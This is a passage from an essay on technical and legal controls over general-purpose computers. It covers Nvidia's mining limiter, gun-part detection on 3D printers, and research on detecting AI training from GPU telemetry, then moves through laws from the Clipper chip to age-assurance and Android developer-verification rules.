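Ethereum mining was a good target because it used memory in an unusual way. Miners made repeated guesses, and each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total, from unpredictable places in a data set of more than four gigabytes. The RTX 3060 could read 360 billion bytes a second, so it could make at most about 44 million guesses a second, however fast its arithmetic was. Few games read memory like that for hours. Nvidia did not publish which signs its detector used, but it said the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and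 the card's firmware checked one another so that owners could not remove the limit.

The limit weakened in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a test driver that lifts the limit on some machines |
| May 2021 | Nvidia announces limited versions of three more powerful cards |
| Autumn 2021 | Mining programs reach about 70% of full speed on limited cards |
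| May 2022 | A mining program reaches full speed on most of them |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining altogether |

The detector therefore worked fully for less than a month on the first card and had some effect for about fourteen months. That was a reasonable result for Nvidia, which wanted to make gaming cards less attractive to miners during a shortage, but it would be a poor one for a government trying to stop a dangerous program permanently. The limit targeted Ethereum's method of mining, so miners could also switch to currencies that used other methods.

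### Gun parts on 3D printers

Several American states have considered bills that would require 3D printers to refuse to print gun parts. A design file describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. Software on a computer cuts the shape into layers and turns each layer into movements for the printer's nozzle. A check for gun parts could run in that software, in the printer, or on a website that the owner sends the file to.

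The simplest check compares the file's hash with those of known gun designs. It will practically never stop a harmless file, but it matches only exact copies. A more flexible check compares shapes. It measures the distances between thousands of random pairs of points on the object's surface and counts how often each distance occurs. The result is the same whichever way the object is facing. In 2018 Giao Pham and colleagues trained a neural network on such measurements to recognise models of weapons.

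Gun parts are much harder to recognise than banknotes because their designers have no reason to add an identifying mark. A complete pistol has a distinctive shape, but a toy pistol can have the same one. A tube or a grip might belong to a gun, a bicycle pump or a power drill, and whether it works as a gun part depends on its exact dimensions, its material and the metal parts added later. A check inside the printer has only the list of nozzle movements and must first reconstruct the shape from them. Hobbyists also build printers from ordinary parts and install firmware that anyone can change. A detector could probably stop people from printing well-known gun designs on new shop-bought printers, but a stricter setting would soon block harmless parts too, such as plumbing fittings.

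### What a chip's activity reveals about AI

An AI program carries no identifying mark either, and its individual operations are ordinary. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Engineering simulations and 3D graphics also multiply matrices. Many recent games run small neural networks to sharpen the picture, so a graphics card that refused all AI would not run part of those games.

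Monfared and colleagues asked what an outsider could learn about a graphics chip without trusting the chip or the computer around it. They send the chip a puzzle and time the answer, which comes late if another program is using the same parts of the chip. They built four such tests and ran them on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the T4 and the H100.

| Test | What the chip has to do | What delays the answer | Cost |
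|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one produces a hash below a target | Other work on the cores and in memory | Continuous power use; slows other programs |
| Delay puzzle | Square large numbers repeatedly, each step using the last result | Other work on the ordinary cores | Continuous power use; slows other programs |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other work on the tensor cores, which are built for matrices | High continuous power use |
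| Memory test | Hash random data stored in the chip's own memory | A program so large that it pushes the data out | Little power, but much of the memory |

The time needed to solve the hash puzzle depends on luck, so the outsider can infer little from one late answer. The random error in the average time over *n* answers is about 1/√*n* of the average, so the outsider needs about a hundred answers to bring it down to 10%. Solving times for the delay puzzle vary much less.

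In the matrix puzzle, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns. The outsider can check the answer without an equally powerful chip by multiplying the claimed product by a random list of numbers, then comparing the result with that of multiplying the same list by the second original matrix and then the first. One check catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five checks miss at most one wrong answer in 32. By a rough count, five checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than solving the puzzle.

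The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and sent challenges at unpredictable moments. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit on the chip alongside the data, so it forced some of the data out, and the delay revealed that the model was running.

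These tests show that a chip is busy but not what it is running, so a chip could not use them to refuse AI. The competing programs in the experiments were language models of different sizes, and a weather simulation that filled the same memory would have delayed the answers too. An inspector could use the method to check whether a supposedly idle chip was working, but Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for raising an alarm and so did not measure how often one would be false.

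### Telling training from other work

A monitor needs to follow a chip's activity over time to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their 1,404 runs covered nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the latest data-centre models, and included training, inference, scientific simulations, rendering, video processing and currency mining. A set of 400 decision trees then classified each 30-second stretch with about 98.2% accuracy.

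Rahman and Tajdari also showed why a simpler measure, arithmetic intensity, would fail to identify training. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about 2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers, so intensity rises with the size of the matrices, whatever they represent. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 set-ups in which an H100 ran a neural network without training it, and 101 had intensities typical of training.

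Training overlaps with inference because it includes the same work. In both, data passes forward through the network to produce an output. Training then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and updates the parameters. Repeating this cycle produces a regular pattern in the readings that doesn't show up in a single measurement.

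Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, detected the same rhythm from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They measured the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other activities, including sorting, plain matrix multiplication and idling. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been 55% accurate. The update step was the most recognisable part of training because power use dips while the chip waits for memory.

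The tests behind that percentage covered only part of ordinary use. The recordings of inference included the stage in which a model processes its input but not the stage in which it generates an answer, and each program ran alone in a loop. An inspector would also have to attach the probe and guard it, which is feasible in a data centre but not in millions of homes. Owners who disguise training are harder to catch, and the chip's built-in readings are useful only if hardware protects them from tampering.

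### False alarms on ordinary computers

A detector that performs well in a laboratory can still raise mostly false alarms in use if the program it looks for is rare there. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training runs and falsely flagged 3.06% of the others. More than 60% of their runs were training, so about 97% of its alarms were correct.

Training would be much rarer on home computers. Suppose a million graphics cards are running and one in a thousand is training a model. At the same error rates, the detector would flag about 989 of the 1,000 cards that are training and about 30,600 of the 999,000 that are not, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari note that a monitor can be set to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but miss more training. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads an inspector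 to look again, but it could ruin somebody's overnight rendering job if the chip stops the program automatically.

Even if a detector identified training without error, a regulator could not use it to find out what the model was for. A student who trains a model to sort holiday photographs may use the same arithmetic as someone who trains a dangerous one. Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their readings reveal nothing about the data or the model, and this does help privacy. But it also makes it harder for a regulator to restrict dangerous work without restricting harmless work too. Ansari adds that training and inference may come to look more alike as AI designs change, which would make it harder for these classifiers to distinguish even those two.

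### Slowing AI without recognising it

A chip could also slow AI without identifying any program. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, with limits on its memory system. Language models depend heavily on the cache, a small on-chip store of recently used data. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculation in reading text by up to 80% but hardly affected the one in writing an answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond mainly slowed the writing calculation, so a chip would need both limits to slow both stages.

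The researchers also applied the limits to six other programs from science, graphics and file conversion. Most slowed down far less than the language model. The exception was a physics simulation that relied on the small memory restricted by one of the limits. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. Six sample programs in a simulator are weak evidence of how the limits would affect games and professional software, especially games that use neural networks. Ma and Forzani intend the limits to switch on only when another system raises an alarm, and that system would still have to recognise dangerous AI.

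Permanent limits would avoid this problem. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) argue that export rules could be written so that companies design gaming chips that are "inherently limited in AI performance". Such rules would have to cover more than raw computing power. Ning and Wentzlaff found chip designs that comply with the existing American limits but generate a language model's answers 27% faster than a restricted chip.

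A gaming card of this kind would still be a general-purpose processor and would run a language model slowly. It would slow the student's photograph sorter and a dangerous model equally. An 80% cut in speed makes a program take five times as long, which could make large-scale training uneconomic, but it would do little to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer and can wait a minute for it instead of twelve seconds.

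## What laws have required of computers

A legislature can require a lock even if it sometimes misidentifies programs, so the difficulty of recognising one kind of program doesn't prevent such a law. No democracy has banned unlocked computers, but governments have required controls in telephones, recorders, televisions and printers, and a few have tried to extend those requirements to PCs.

### The Clipper chip

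In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and leave the police a way to listen. The National Security Agency had designed it to work like this:

1. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies each held one part, and neither part was any use alone.
2. When two people began a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key.
3. Each chip sent a block of data containing the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip at the other end would not work unless the checksum was right.
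4. Police with legal authority could record the call, collect the two parts from the agencies and recover the temporary key.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that the block's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average with a prototype card for PCs. The caller could then use the NSA's encryption without sending a block that would help the police decrypt the call.

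The standard was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones. PC owners could install PGP, a free encryption program with no spare key. In September 1997 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to ban the sale of new encryption products, including software, that gave the police no access. It would have made some ordinary programs illegal to sell but put no requirements on computers. Doctorow's theory predicts that a stronger proposal will follow when a weak one fails. This one came within four years, but the full House never voted on it.

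### Recorders and the exception for computers

Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of copies. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System. A recorder with this system marks each copy it makes of an original disc and cannot copy anything that has the mark. Manufacturers also had to pay a 2% royalty on each recorder.

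The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 applied to devices whose recording function had the "primary purpose" of making private audio copies. In 1998 the record industry sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music and took its files from a PC. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio. The court also said the Act did not cover computers and their hard drives, because copying music was not their primary purpose.

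Digital tape never became popular at home, and people copied music on computers, which the Act had exempted. This exemption made the rule nearly useless, so anyone who wanted an effective rule had a reason to regulate computers next, as one would expect from Doctorow's argument.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 made it illegal to break a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. For a first offence committed for profit, the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. But the Act does not require anyone to build a lock, and one clause expressly leaves makers of electronics and computers free to design products that don't respond to any particular copy control. Congress made an exception for analogue video recorders, which had to respond to a signal that spoils copies of protected tapes.

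The DMCA therefore strengthens whatever locks manufacturers fit. The owner of a PC that accepts her own keys has no lock to break, but the owner of a phone that doesn't accept them depends on exemptions that the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years. Since 2010 these have allowed owners to break a phone's lock to run other software, and later ones added tablets and televisions. The Librarian refused a similar request for games consoles in 2012. An exemption covers breaking the lock but does not legalise distributing the tool for doing so, so it helps engineers most.

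### Two attempts to cover every digital device

Senator Hollings's bill of March 2002 would have covered every PC and most operating systems, because it applied to any hardware or software that copied copyrighted works in digital form, played them, or fetched them for another device to play. Manufacturers, publishers and consumer groups would have had about a year to agree on a standard copy control. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have chosen one. After that, nobody could have sold a new device without it, though people could still have resold their old ones.

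An owner who can replace the operating system can remove a software copy control, so an effective standard would have had to prevent that. The bill is the closest Congress has come to considering prohibition, though it never got a committee vote. Companies as large as Intel opposed it, and an Intel executive had testified against the idea at a Senate hearing. This supports the view that a bill about computers attracts richer opponents than a bill about tape recorders.

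The FCC tried a narrower rule in November 2003. Its "broadcast flag" rule covered devices made after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital television, including tuner cards for PCs. Each device would have had to look for a marker in the broadcast and, if it found one, save the programme only in a protected form. The device would also have had to withstand tampering by an ordinary user. A tuner run by free software could hardly have complied, because its owner could delete the code that looked for the marker.

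Libraries and consumer groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in May 2005, eight weeks before it was due to start. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over transmissions, but not over what a receiver does with a programme after receiving it. It did not hold that such a rule would violate anybody's rights. Congress could have revived the flag with a short statute, and the studios asked for one, but Congress never passed it.

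A dispute over Wi-Fi routers, which are small computers with radios, had more effect on owners. In 2015 the FCC asked manufacturers to explain how they stopped people from installing firmware that let the radio transmit on forbidden frequencies or at excessive power. The FCC said it had no intention of banning independent firmware, but TP-Link found it simpler and cheaper to block all of it on its American routers than to lock only the radio controls. In 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle a case about routers that could exceed the power limits, and promised to work with open-source developers so that owners could install other firmware again.

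### Green Dam and Russia's list of apps

The Chinese government went further than Congress. In May 2009 its industry ministry ordered that every PC sold in mainland China from 1 July, including imports, come with a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort, either installed or on a disc. Green Dam blocked listed websites and used large areas of skin colour as a sign of pornography. It ran only on Windows, and owners could remove it.

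Researchers at the University of Michigan found in less than a day that any website a user visited could exploit flaws in Green Dam to take over the PC. A Californian company said the developers had copied its filter. American officials complained that the order broke trade rules, and many Chinese internet users mocked it. On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order. In August the minister said that home users could decide whether to install the program, but schools and internet cafés would still have to.

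Even if the Chinese government had not retreated, Green Dam would not have locked down PCs, since an owner could delete it or install Linux. Its failure is also weak evidence that the government could not control PCs if it were determined to. The government already filtered the network and could punish the companies that ran Chinese websites, so it had little need for a program on each PC.

Russia has had a less strict rule of the same kind since April 2021. Sellers must install Russian programs on new phones, tablets, computers and smart televisions. Buyers can delete the programs, which may be one reason the rule has lasted.

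### North Korea

North Korea comes closest to the world of Stallman's story. Its state computer centre produces Red Star, an operating system based on Linux. Two German researchers, Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, analysed version 3 and presented the results in December 2015. Its programs compare the hashes of important system files with a stored list and restart the computer if any have changed. Red Star also marks documents, pictures and videos with an encrypted form of the hard disk's serial number. Each computer a file passes through adds its own mark, so the authorities can reconstruct who gave it to whom.

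Red Star's protections are weaker than they sound. It installs on an ordinary PC, and the researchers found that a skilled user could get past the protections by disabling them in the right order. A foreign lecturer who taught in Pyongyang also reported that many computers there ran old versions of Windows.

The tablets are stricter. A year later the same researchers and a colleague examined the Woolim, a Chinese-made Android tablet from which the North Koreans had removed the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth parts. It opens only files signed by the government or by the tablet itself. An owner can view her own photographs, but a photograph she copies to a friend's tablet won't open. A program also takes a screenshot whenever she starts an app, and she can view the screenshots but not delete them.

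If an allowlist includes an interpreter, people can use it to run unapproved scripts. Requiring signatures on data as well as programs mostly prevents this, because a script from elsewhere needs a signature too. It also means people can hardly exchange anything, which the designers presumably intended.

Some people still get round the locks. A 2022 report by Schiess and the journalist Martyn Williams described two North Koreans who had broken the controls on their phones before they escaped the country. A 2020 North Korean law included penalties for installing a "phone manipulation program". This is the ban on tools that Stallman imagined, and it reinforces locks that the state already supplied.

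The Woolim shows that a poor country can lock down computers cheaply, using hardware from an ordinary factory and ordinary cryptography. We can learn much less from it about whether a country with shops full of foreign computers, a software industry and an open internet could do the same, because North Korea had none of these to give up.

### Operating systems that ask for an age

American states have recently begun to regulate the operating systems of ordinary PCs, to protect children rather than copyright. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It then sends app stores and apps a signal showing which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and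 Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that the signal does not identify the child. Nobody checks the answer, but a developer whose app receives the signal can no longer claim not to know the user's age.

The first version did not exempt free operating systems, many of which volunteers produce. heise's *No age check for Linux* reports that two large projects, systemd and elementary OS, prepared to comply, while GrapheneOS and Ageless Linux opposed the law. Carl Richell, founder of the Linux computer maker System76, worked with Colorado legislators on an exemption there, and California followed. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reports that California's amending act became law on 10 September, after the Assembly approved the final version by 69 votes to none.

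| | California | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who must ask for an age | Providers of operating systems with account setup | Operating system providers that run or pre-install an app store | Device makers, system providers and app stores that offer account setup |
| Who can receive the signal | App stores and app developers | Apps from commercial app stores | Social platforms, if the user consents |
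| Free operating systems | Exempt if the licence lets people copy, share and change them | Exempt if the provider also leaves people free to install changed versions | No exemption |
| Maximum penalty | $7,500 per child for an intentional violation | $7,500 per child for an intentional violation | $50,000 per violation |

Under the extra condition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051*, a company that built a phone on free software and published all its code would get no exemption if the phone rejected altered versions. It might get one in California, where the exemption depends only on the licence. *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age* (Rudra, 2026) describes Colorado's clause as blocking platforms from locking down modified versions. This overstates the clause's effect, because a company may still lock its devices as long as it asks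 for users' ages.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Children's Online Social Media Safety Act* is the hardest on free software. It defines an operating system provider as "a commercial or non-profit entity", which would include the foundations behind several versions of Linux. The act's duties apply only to providers that offer an account setup feature, and a court might have to decide whether choosing a login name on a Linux laptop counts as one.

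California's law also defines a provider loosely, as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer. Read literally, that includes the woman who compiled her own kernel, and she can't claim the exemption because she doesn't distribute her system. The attorney general is unlikely to pursue her, since the penalties depend on the number of children affected, but the legislature probably wasn't thinking about people like her when it wrote the definition.

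None of the three statutes stops an owner from erasing the operating system, running an unapproved program or typing a false birthday. They therefore don't support the title of Trevino's *Age Assurance Laws and the End of General Purpose Computing*. Trevino argues in the paper that such laws are "fundamentally reshaping the relationship between citizens, their devices, and the state".

The argument is stronger as a forecast. A self-declared age is easy to fake, so legislators who find that children lie may ask for proof. heise reports that critics fear a requirement to identify oneself to a state agency, and that New York is preparing a stricter draft. An age signal that children could not forge would probably have to come from software they could not alter, and apps would need remote attestation to verify that it did. A free operating system could then be exempt from the law but still useless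 for any app that required the signal. Holwerda (2026), in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories*, doubts that the exemptions are much of a win. Holwerda discusses them alongside Microsoft's announcement of a Windows Age API, which will offer age information to apps and services across Windows.

So far California has moved the other way. In an EFF post, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, Alajaji (2026) reports that the legislature removed language that would have threatened people's privacy "just to browse the internet". The final act also forbids anyone to request an age signal unless a law requires it, so a bank could not demand one just because it was available.

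Other states regulate app stores instead, and some require a parent's consent before a child downloads an app, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026*. By June 2026, ACT | The App Association's *The ABCs of Age Verification in the United States* (2026) had counted at least 50 state proposals of this type and two in Congress. The two in Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), Congress keeps trying and failing to legislate, and states pass laws and then delay them. Trevino notes that a federal court suspended the Texas law in late 2025 because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

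### Printers that must refuse gun parts

Most American gun laws apply to people who make, sell or own guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) explains that New York's 2026 law on 3D printers is unusual because it targets the equipment. The law could force companies to equip printers sold for homes and businesses with technology that blocks gun parts. Supporters point to the rise in privately made guns that police recovered and reported to federal authorities, from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report containing those figures did not include the number made with 3D printers.

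California followed with AB 2047, which passed the Senate 30 to 10 and the Assembly 60 to 18. The governor signed it in September. Stevenson (2026) writes in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* that the amended bill avoided the technical problems by starting a waiting period that runs to 1 July 2027. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, printers that people already own are exempt, and the main requirement can't begin until ASTM, which writes engineering standards, has acted.

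Washington state considered a similar bill in 2026 but did not enact it. *California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns*, a press release from the gun-control group Everytown that Dbt2 (2026) posted to a news forum, calls California the second state to require such safeguards.

Like Senator Hollings, California's legislators decided that a control should exist and left engineers to work out how to build it. The law may never have much effect if ASTM finds no method reliable enough, but if it accepts a poor one, people who buy new printers will have to deal with the mistakes.

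These laws apply to printers, not to the computers that prepare the files. They could still affect those computers if manufacturers comply by making printers accept files only from approved software. A PC would still run any program its owner liked, but only approved programs could send files to the printer.

### Scanning on phones in Britain and the European Union

Encrypted messages are unreadable between the sender's device and the recipient's, so any search of them for images of child abuse has to happen on one of those devices. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to detect such images. To comply, an encrypted service would probably have had to build a scanner into its app to check each picture before sending it. After more than three years of argument, the member states' governments agreed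 in November 2025 on a position without compulsory scanning for negotiations with the European Parliament.

The Commission's proposal put the duty to scan on the service, not the device. An owner who could install any program could therefore switch to a messaging app without a scanner, just as PC owners in the 1990s could use PGP. To prevent this, a government would have to control which apps people install, which is much easier on an iPhone than on a PC.

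Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use approved technology to find images of child abuse. The government told Parliament that Ofcom would not use the power on private messages until the technology was feasible. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords in the winter of 2025–26 would require sellers to supply phones and tablets with "tamper-proof" system software that prevents people from recording, sending or viewing such images.

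On those devices the amendment would come close to prohibiting people from changing their operating system, though nobody drafted it for that purpose. Software that the owner can replace isn't tamper-proof, so a seller could comply only by locking the phone. The amendment left out laptops and desktops, which can display the same pictures. Ending that exemption would be an obvious next demand for the amendment's supporters, as ending the exemption in the Audio Home Recording Act once was for record companies.

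### Code as speech

In the United States, owners and programmers have sought protection under the First Amendment. American export rules in the 1990s treated strong encryption programs as weapons, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a licence to publish one he had written. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, so the appeals ruling never became a binding precedent.

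Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on a website, won a more durable decision in 2000, when another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that a program's practical effects could justify regulation, and it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

Film studios relied on that qualification when they sued Eric Corley, whose magazine had published DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS was speech but upheld an order against publishing it or knowingly linking to it. The judges reasoned that the DMCA restricts what the program does, not what it expresses. Matthew Green, a security researcher, and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, later challenged the DMCA's ban itself. A federal appeals court rejected their arguments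 in *Green v. Department of Justice* in 2022 and again in 2024.

Courts have thus protected code much more as an explanation than as a tool. A state could hardly ban a book that explains how to write a kernel. But none of these rulings prevents a state from requiring a signature check in every processor, because a rule about how a chip starts up regulates a product and restricts expression only indirectly. Programmers could reply that a printed kernel is much less useful than one that runs, and a court might take that argument seriously if the rule made publishing free software pointless.

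A company could also object to having to write the locking software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to create software that would help the agency unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that making its engineers write and sign code was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no appeals court has ruled on the argument.

### A right to compute

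Montana has tried to protect computers more directly. Its Right to Compute Act of April 2025 requires state restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to laws on speech. A Montana statute against unlocked laptops would almost certainly fail that test, and the state would have to show why a printer law like California's needed to cover every printer.

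The Act doesn't bind the federal government, whose laws override it. It also doesn't bind Apple, Microsoft or a bank, so it doesn't help an owner with a locked phone or a refused login. A later legislature can repeal it or pass a statute that makes an exception. It protects only lawful uses, and the state has some power to decide which uses those are. The AI industry had an interest in the Act, since a data centre is a computational resource too.

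In 2025 an Ohio bill proposed a similar right to compute, and New Hampshire legislators proposed adding one to the state constitution, where it would be harder to undo than in a statute. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has published a model bill. All of these measures restrict governments, and none would give owners a right to install their own keys.

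### From recorders to operating systems

Most legislators have targeted devices with one main job and excluded PCs, and the Chip Security Act also excludes ordinary processors. Attempts to include PCs have usually failed. Hollings's bill died without a vote, a court threw out the broadcast flag, and the Chinese ministry backed down on Green Dam. The rules that lasted impose much less on owners. Russian buyers can delete the required programs, and Californians can enter a false age. Only North Korea has combined locked devices with criminal penalties for unlocking them, and even there PCs are less restricted than tablets.

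The failure of earlier measures does not show that governments respect general-purpose computers. The broadcast flag failed because of limits on an agency's powers, and Green Dam failed partly because the program was so bad. The American record is also mostly about copyright, where Hollywood faced a much larger computer industry. Child safety is a stronger cause than copyright. California's amendments passed the Assembly with no votes against, and the law's definitions explicitly include the "general-purpose computing device" that the 1992 Act left out. However, the same amendments exempted free operating systems after their developers explained the problem to legislators. Lawmakers moving towards prohibition would have had to refuse that exemption.

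Laws increasingly give duties to whoever already controls a platform. A government that wants to change something on millions of devices can write to Apple, Google and Microsoft, which can make the change with an update. It has no comparable way to reach everyone who compiles their own kernel. Unlocked PCs remain legal under this approach, but it gives governments a reason to prefer that most people use locked devices, and not to intervene when manufacturers lock more of them.

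## How manufacturers and online services close devices without a law

Walker expected that where no government required locked computers, vendors would bundle the controls with features that customers wanted. His example was Microsoft's Media Player 9, which people installed for its other features and which came with copy controls. The iPhone fits this forecast well. No law made Apple lock it, and Apple had sold three billion by July 2025. The sales show that the lock did not put most buyers off, but we can't tell from them whether buyers wanted it, because Apple has never sold an iPhone without the lock.

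### Who holds the keys

| Device | Who approves the operating system | Can the owner replace it? | Can the owner install apps from outside the maker's store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple | No | Mostly only where a law requires it, as in the EU |
| Games console | The console maker | No | Generally no |
| Android phone | The phone maker | On some models, such as Google's Pixels | Yes, with growing restrictions |
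| Windows PC | The PC maker and Microsoft, and usually the owner too | Yes, on nearly all models | Yes |
| Mac with an Apple chip | Apple, unless the owner authorises another system | Yes, though other systems support only some models | Yes |

Apple's products show that whether a device is locked depends little on its chip. In 2021 Apple sold an iPad Pro and a MacBook Air with the same M1 processor. The iPad runs only Apple's system, but the MacBook's owner can hold down the power button, enter a password and allow the machine to run a kernel that Apple has never reviewed. Requiring these steps gives the Mac much of the protection against viruses that Schoen wanted from Owner Override. However, Apple publishes no manuals for the chip, so the volunteers who brought Linux to these Macs had to work out the hardware for themselves.

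A Pixel comes close to offering Doctorow's "certainty". Its owner can unlock the bootloader, install GrapheneOS with the project's keys, and relock it. The phone then checks for GrapheneOS every time it starts.

Manufacturers can also remove a feature after the sale. Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with an option to install Linux, then removed the option with an update in April 2010. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online games. Sony later settled a class action over the change. In 2025 Samsung's One UI 8 software removed the option to unlock the bootloader from phones that had offered it.

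### Microsoft's two rules of 2012

PC makers that wanted Microsoft's approval for Windows 8 had to turn on secure boot. On Intel-type PCs, Microsoft also required them to let an owner who was physically present turn it off or install other keys. On ARM tablets, the same rules barred manufacturers from allowing either.

Microsoft never fully explained the difference, but its position in the two markets probably accounts for it. Windows ran on more than 90% of PCs, so a rule that kept rival systems off them would have risked a competition case. Many businesses also wanted their new PCs to run Windows 7, which did not support secure boot. On ARM tablets, Microsoft had no older version of Windows to support and hardly any customers. Apple's locked tablet was already selling very well, and no regulator had objected to it.

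The locked tablets sold badly, and Microsoft wrote off $900 million on them in 2013. Two years later, its rules for Windows 10 let PC makers decide whether users could turn off Secure Boot. Nearly all of them kept the option, and many of today's ARM laptops have it too. Anyone who runs a home-made kernel therefore depends on the habits of PC makers and the needs of their business customers. The option has survived this way for over a decade, but no one has promised to keep it.

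### Google's register of Android developers

Android phones have long let their owners install apps from any website or store, a practice known as sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) that every app would have to come from a developer who had registered with Google and proved their identity. Frey, a Google vice-president, compared this to an identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app.

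Google's developer verification rule covers certified Android devices, which come with Google's own services. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). Developers must supply a legal name, address, email address and telephone number, and may also have to supply government identification, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, says developers must also pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide evidence of their private signing key, and list their apps.

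Frey's timetable left no room for unregistered apps. Google later made room for some. Students and hobbyists can share an app without a fee or government identification, at first with 20 devices and now with 50. A phone's owner can also install an unregistered app from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, or use what Google calls the advanced flow. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists its steps:

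1. The owner opens the phone's developer options and switches on the setting that allows apps from unverified developers.
2. She unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring her.
3. She restarts the phone.
4. She waits 24 hours.
5. She returns to the setting and allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

A swindler on the telephone could talk a customer through Owner Override, and this design makes that harder. The restart ends the call, and the day's wait gives the customer time to ask someone else. Walker also foresaw this arrangement, describing trusted computers on which experts could add software suppliers to their own lists but typical users would never need to.

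Android's developer verification check began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's. In January 2027 Google will start extending it to every country and then, over several months, to every source of apps. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, by Google's figures, registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

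A one-time, one-day wait will hardly bother an enthusiast. It hurts the developer of an unregistered app much more, because few people will go through five steps and wait a day to try a stranger's program.

### What Google's malware figures can show

Frey justified the rule with an analysis that found "over 50 times more malware" from sideloaded sources on the internet than in apps available through Google Play. By March 2026 Google put the figure at 90 times, according to *Android developer verification*, daily.dev's summary of Google's announcement. The rise could reflect more malware or a different way of counting.

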